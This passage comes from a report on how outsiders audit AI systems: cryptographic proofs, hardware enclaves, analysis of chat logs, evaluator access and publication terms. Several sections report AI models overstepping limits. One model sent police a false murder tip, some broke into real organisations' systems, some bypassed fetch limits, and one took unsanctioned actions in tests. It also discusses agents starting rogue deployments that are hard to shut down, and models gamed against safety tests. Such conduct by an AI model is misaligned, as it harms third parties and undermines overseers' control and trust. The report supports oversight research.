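samples. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), a margin of 5 percentage points takes 600 samples and a margin of 1 point takes 14,979. The first audit cost $0.42 and the second $10.59, so an answer five times as precise cost 25 times as much.

The most expensive audit measured how changing the system's inputs would alter its recommendations. It required ZkAudit to prove the training twice, which cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that this is 0.07% of the average cost of a financial audit at a large US company. But the system was trained on only about 900,000 film ratings, so the comparison is a poor guide to the cost of auditing a commercial system.

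ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. The developer also must train the model using rounded arithmetic that the proof system can handle, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on the three image datasets. If a company has already trained a model in the usual way, it therefore could not use ZkAudit to prove how it did so.

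### Proofs about language models

Proving how a developer trained a large language model still takes too much computation to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier method, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image classifier. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and each step of training a large language model involves far more calculation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says researchers are only beginning to prototype proofs of training.

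In October 2026, Liang and colleagues proposed proving the finished model's test result instead. For the operations they covered, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check each proof in under half a second. These times are for a text of 512 tokens, so a test with 500 prompts of that length might take around 18 hours on the largest model if each prompt needed a separate proof.

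The auditor can choose what to measure. The auditor could check for bias by comparing the model's average error on texts about two groups, or look for memorisation by supplying one person's medical history and measuring how well the model predicts each next word. Unusually accurate predictions suggest memorisation but don't prove it.

However, the auditor has to give the developer that medical history, because this method does not keep the questions secret. Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the weights before it sees the questions, so it cannot adjust the model to fit them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate based on a test the developer already knew may not hold on new data. Evaluators would therefore need fresh questions for each audit, whereas an enclave can keep questions secret so that they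 can be reused.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits when someone requests a particular check and wants evidence that others can verify again without trusting any hardware. It recommends enclaves when the parties are willing to trust the manufacturer. Enclaves are currently more practical for large language models because they can run almost any test without the extra computation needed to prove every calculation.

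### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of the main commercial enclaves, including products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia (Georgia Tech, *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*). Intel (2025) replied that its enclaves were not designed to resist such attacks and that the research did not change this position. AMD takes the same view and does not plan to provide a fix (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

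It therefore matters who owns the data center. In the Gemini trial, the model ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on Google not to attack its own machines. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is too strong if Google could read them by tampering with its hardware. Such tampering would have to be deliberate, though, and the enclave still protected the prompts well against the more ordinary risk that someone at Google would save them and later include them in training data.

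In an independent data centre, the evaluators would not depend on the developer in this way, but the developer would have to trust the data centre with its weights, which are worth far more than a set of questions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that a false result from one would stand out. Using several enclaves makes the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave can leak them.

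### Whether the data and the model are genuine

Attestation can show that a particular program ran, and a hash can identify the exact file it used, but neither shows that the file is genuine or complete. Suppose the self-harm team sends an enclave a program that counts how often a chatbot failed to give a helpline number. If the developer deletes the 200 worst conversations before encrypting its logs, the enclave will accurately count the failures in the remaining conversations and sign a misleading total.

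If the developer published a cryptographic commitment to each conversation when storing it, the auditor could later tell how many had been deleted, but not why. The developer may have deleted some because users asked, or because it routinely deletes chats after 30 days. Commitments also cannot reveal a conversation that the developer never recorded. The auditor can catch some of these gaps by planting chats through test accounts, as long as the program can search for them.

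The developer might also load a safer model for the audit than the one it sells. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too. Each answer would come with a signed statement that the model has the same hash as the audited one, and a user who received a dangerous answer could prove which model produced it. Few developers would do this at the prices in the 2025 prototype, but the cost would be modest if Nvidia's figure of less than 5% holds in practice.

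ZkAudit can prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset, which an enclave that only runs tests cannot do. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated data. A developer that had falsified the diagnoses in a medical dataset could still prove that it had trained its model correctly on that dataset.

### What the results reveal

The agreed output can reveal what the enclave hides. Suppose the program lets an auditor enter any phrase and returns the number of chats that contain it. An auditor who enters a neighbour's name and the word "overdose" learns something private if the count is one. The program therefore has to limit what auditors can ask or make the answers less precise, for example with differential privacy, and this again makes rare harms harder to study.

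Tests of a model can reveal more without exposing users. In the Gemini trial, AVERI decrypted the model's full answers and its staff graded them. But an auditor with unlimited answers could use them to train a copy of the model. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not prevent people from extracting a model through its answers, so a developer may insist on limiting how many answers an auditor gets.

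### Asking new questions

Auditors often learn what to look for only after seeing the first results. In an enclave, each change to the analysis requires a new program that the developer must approve. The developer therefore learns what the auditor suspects and can refuse or delay approval.

The developer and auditor can agree on a program without agreeing on every question in advance. If they approve one that passes any prompt to the model and returns the answer, the auditor can explore freely without the developer reading the prompts. They could also approve tools for examining the model's activations, which would give the auditor a form of white-box access without a copy of the weights. It is much harder to allow this freedom with interaction logs, because a program that answers any question about the chats can eventually reveal their contents.

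### Personal data in an enclave

Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including storing and erasing them. A developer that loads users' conversations into an enclave therefore needs a legal basis even if nobody reads them, and an exception under Article 9 if the conversations concern health. As in a secure research environment, the self-harm team could be a controller without seeing the conversations. The company that hosts the enclave would probably be a processor, even though it normally cannot read them.

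The main legal obstacle to the self-harm study is the need for that exception, and an enclave does not remove it. An enclave can help with other conditions, because the team would receive less data. When the developer weighed users' interests against the value of the research, it could argue that the risk to users was lower.

Zero-knowledge proofs raise the same issue, because the developer has to process the training data to make the proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest publishing hashes of the data as commitments, but someone who suspects that a short record is in the dataset can hash it and look for a match. A match could confirm, for example, that a particular patient was in the data. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

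## Access on terms set by the developer

Even in a hardware enclave, evaluators can run only programs that the developer has approved. Most other deep access to leading AI models also depends on the developer's consent. Unless a regulator or court intervenes, the developer decides who may examine a model, what they may see, how long they have and often what they may publish.

### Structured access

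*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers keep powerful models on their own servers and let people use them remotely, instead of giving out copies. The developer restricts what users can do and stops them from bypassing the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system. This is easier when the model runs on the developer's servers than on a user's computer.

Shevlane wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading while letting people use safe ones. An auditor often has to bring out a dangerous ability to measure it, so an interface built for the public hinders the audit. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed separate research interfaces that would let approved researchers fine-tune a model, compare its versions and see some of its internal values.

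Developers have given outsiders only partial access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given academics free credit for their ordinary interfaces, which saves them money but lets them see little more than a paying customer can. Invited evaluators may get an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working out an answer. A few evaluators may also read internal documents and question staff under a confidentiality agreement.

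### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access to models. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had let the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test versions with and without safeguards, learn how the safeguards worked, and see live scores from the filters that block dangerous answers. From the scores, testers could see how close a failed attack had come to working, which a refusal alone does not show. OpenAI gave the UK institute a version of its model that did not refuse harmful requests, and received more than a dozen vulnerability reports in return.

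In 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against hacking switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has had more access to documents. When it reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, METR received the unredacted text, a draft review by an Anthropic team, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a review of a later report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In another review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, which ordinary readers cannot do because they don't know what was removed.

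METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. No one could have answered that question through a public interface, because it concerned unreleased models and the companies' internal monitoring.

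The employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October went further. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR worked under several different sets of terms in 2026:

| Project | What METR could see | What the company could control |
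|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Strongest internal models, raw chains of thought, non-public information | Release of its non-public information, but not approval of the public report |
| Review of misalignment risk, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review |
| Review of risks from automated research, published 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |
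| Embedded team, from October | Nearly everything available to Anthropic's risk team | No veto over the risk analysis |

The two reviews appeared 16 days apart and concerned the same Anthropic report, but only one drew on much more than the report itself. Readers therefore learn little about how thorough an evaluation was from the evaluator's name, and they also need to know the terms of access.

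These projects mainly covered models, internal documents and test records. They were not designed to find out what happens to ordinary users, which requires interaction logs.

### Studying chats without reading them

Anthropic studies its users' chats with a tool called Clio, which it introduced in December 2024. Clio lets staff look for patterns without reading individual conversations:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
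2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar.
3. A language model gives each group a title and description, and sorts the groups into broader topics.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Staff see the groups, their sizes and how they change over time.

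In the first published study, Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations. The largest group, over 10% of them, was about building websites and apps. On artificial chats whose topics the researchers already knew, Clio reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's safety staff used it to discover a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although each request looked harmless by itself. In June 2025 the company published a study of people who turn to Claude for emotional support, based on about 4.5 million conversations. Emotional support conversations made up 2.9% of the total, and Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of them.

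That last figure is close to what the self-harm team wants to know, but the team could make little use of it without knowing what users had asked for. A low rate of resistance is reassuring if users asked for ordinary advice, but alarming if they asked for help to starve themselves. Anthropic chose the question, the definition of resistance and the model that applied it, and readers cannot check these choices against the chats.

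Grouping can also distort counts of rare topics. Suppose 1,000 of a million chats mention self-harm. If the software finds 94% of them but wrongly adds 1% of the other chats, the group will contain 940 real cases and 9,990 false ones. The total would be about 11 times the true number, and an outsider who saw only the total could not tell. Missed cases are just as hard to see. If a chatbot told 12 people to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the software would probably place their chats in a large group about medicines, where an outsider could not distinguish them from the rest.

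Independent programmers have published their own versions of Clio, so auditors can test the method on public chats, but they cannot check how it performed on those held by Anthropic. Anthropic has published tables of totals from its studies of how people use Claude at work. Outsiders can reanalyse these totals but cannot regroup the chats behind them.

No leading developer appears to let outsiders run their own queries on its logs. Joint studies come closest. For example, the Harvard economist David Deming worked with OpenAI staff on a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, in which a model classified the messages and no researcher read them. But OpenAI chose its collaborators, and a critic of the company could not have demanded the same access.

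A developer could let outsiders query such a system without showing anyone a chat. The self-harm team would write the categories, the developer's model would apply them, and the team would receive totals, much as Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its welfare records. The team could plant its own chats to check that the model labelled them correctly, but it would still need approved people to read a sample of real chats, because planted ones may be easier to classify than those of people in distress.

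### The false police tip

Developers' records of their own tests are as hard to access as their chat logs. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

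Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so it does not seem to have affected the investigation.

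For those 72 days, the tip was in the website's records, where nothing linked it to an AI company, and Anthropic had the log that explained it but had not noticed. An auditor with black-box access might have shown that the model tends to fill in forms it should leave alone, but only someone searching Anthropic's logs could have found that it had already done so on a police website.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or fee, or bypassed limits on the web pages it could fetch. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved and some details because it did not want to expose weaknesses in their systems and they had asked not to be named. These are good reasons, but without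 the missing information outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusion that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can examine the Philadelphia case more closely because the police spoke about it publicly.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing something embarrassing that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But it can disclose only what its own searches find, and an earlier search had missed something worse. In July it scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in.

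Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as severe. In July, the company had said that the models in the first three cases appeared to believe their targets were simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

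The fourth case came to light because Anthropic had to assemble the records for METR, before METR had read any of them. METR's agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs, but it could refuse an extension.

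### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators usually sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see confidential material, and need internal rules to comply with it. METR (2026) lets only the people working on an evaluation see an unreleased model's answers, and refers to each such model by an animal codename.

Publication terms matter more to the public. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto can still affect a report if evaluators leave out what they expect the company to reject, and a list of redactions would not show those omissions.

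The four-company pilot had no such veto, but METR reports other limits. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central nor solidly defensible, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

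All four companies stayed in the pilot, but if the arrangement becomes routine, the right to leave silently could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies take part and the two with the worst private findings withdraw. Readers would see eight fairly good results and not know that two were missing. Publishing a list of participants at the start would solve this without revealing any secrets.

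Later terms gave METR more freedom. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could tell readers if it did. The right to redact evidently did not stop METR from disagreeing in public. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself.

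Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But AI companies give METR free access and usage, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew this support could make METR's other work harder. Financial auditors face a similar conflict of interest, but Cen and Alur point out that public bodies such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the US oversee them. No equivalent body oversees AI evaluators.

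No agreement with the developer removes the GDPR's conditions if embedded evaluators read European users' chats.

### Testing without permission

Auditors without an agreement with the developer can test its public product, but they are bound by its terms of use. These commonly forbid reverse engineering, automated collection of answers and attempts to bypass safeguards, all ordinary audit methods. A developer can close an auditor's account without going to court. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened new accounts to continue the work.

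In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer good-faith researchers two kinds of protection, or "safe harbour". The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical one protects their accounts from suspension, with independent review if the developer thinks a researcher has broken the rules. Both matter because a developer that promises not to sue can still stop a study by closing the researcher's account.

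A legal exemption alone would do little, as an example from US copyright law shows. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It found that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, which the exemption would not have changed.

Longpre and colleagues extended their proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want researchers to report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that protect researchers who do this, and a shared system would send each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw. The proposal borrows from software security, where many companies already invite outsiders to report bugs.

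A developer may worry that someone caught misusing its model will claim to be a researcher. Rules of conduct help with this because under them, protection depends on what people did and how they reported it, not on who employs them. A journalist or campaign group could therefore qualify more easily than under the Digital Services Act. But a safe harbour only protects tests that people can already run, and doesn't give them access to logs, training data or weights.

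### The developers' case for control

Anthropic cites the usual security and commercial reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety, and offers evaluators confidential access instead. On this view, a company would show outsiders much less if it had to make public everything it showed them.

The accidents of 2026 are a stronger argument for letting developers set the terms of access. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet without their usual safeguards. The UK institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, as was then its normal practice, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards can therefore cause the harm they are trying to measure. Anthropic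 now sets requirements for partners who want to run unreleased models in this way.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, questions how much confidential assessment can achieve in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the tests that do exist. If experts have to rely on judgement, other experts need to see the evidence to challenge that judgement.

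Cotra's objection matters less when one trusted person with the logs can answer a factual question, such as whether a model sent a form to the police. It matters much more for METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the warning threshold, because readers have to choose between two judgements without seeing all the data behind either. The accidents justify strict conditions on how evaluators run dangerous tests, but not a veto over what evaluators write, which protects the company's reputation without making anyone safer.

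### Two attempts at fixed standards

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, would replace some of these negotiations with common terms. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks.

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. They can show that they looked by, for example, keeping a public call for applicants open for 20 business days. After release, they must also give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with both versions' chains of thought where available.

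The Code also addresses several of the problems with private agreements. Signatories may not train on evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not endanger public safety or misuse personal data, and must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A veto like the one in METR's October contract would be hard to reconcile with this limit if the Code applied to the work.

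Companies still write the criteria for choosing evaluators and initially decide how many are "adequate". The ban on retaliation does not protect uninvited researchers. The required access covers models and their chains of thought, but not training data or interaction logs. It could therefore help the self-harm team test a chatbot, but not find out what the chatbot had told real users.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The first level is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, close to the best current practice. Higher levels require more access to internal information and staff, and more continuous checking. At the highest level, auditors could detect a company actively trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of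 the most advanced models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

A published level would show readers that METR's two reviews of the same risk report did not deserve equal confidence. It would also discourage companies from presenting a week of black-box testing as a full audit. But someone has to check that the auditor had the access the level requires, and at the lower levels auditors still depend on the company to tell them which records exist. Anthropic overlooked a set of its own transcripts by accident. Catching a company that hid a set on purpose would require the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues do not think is achievable yet.
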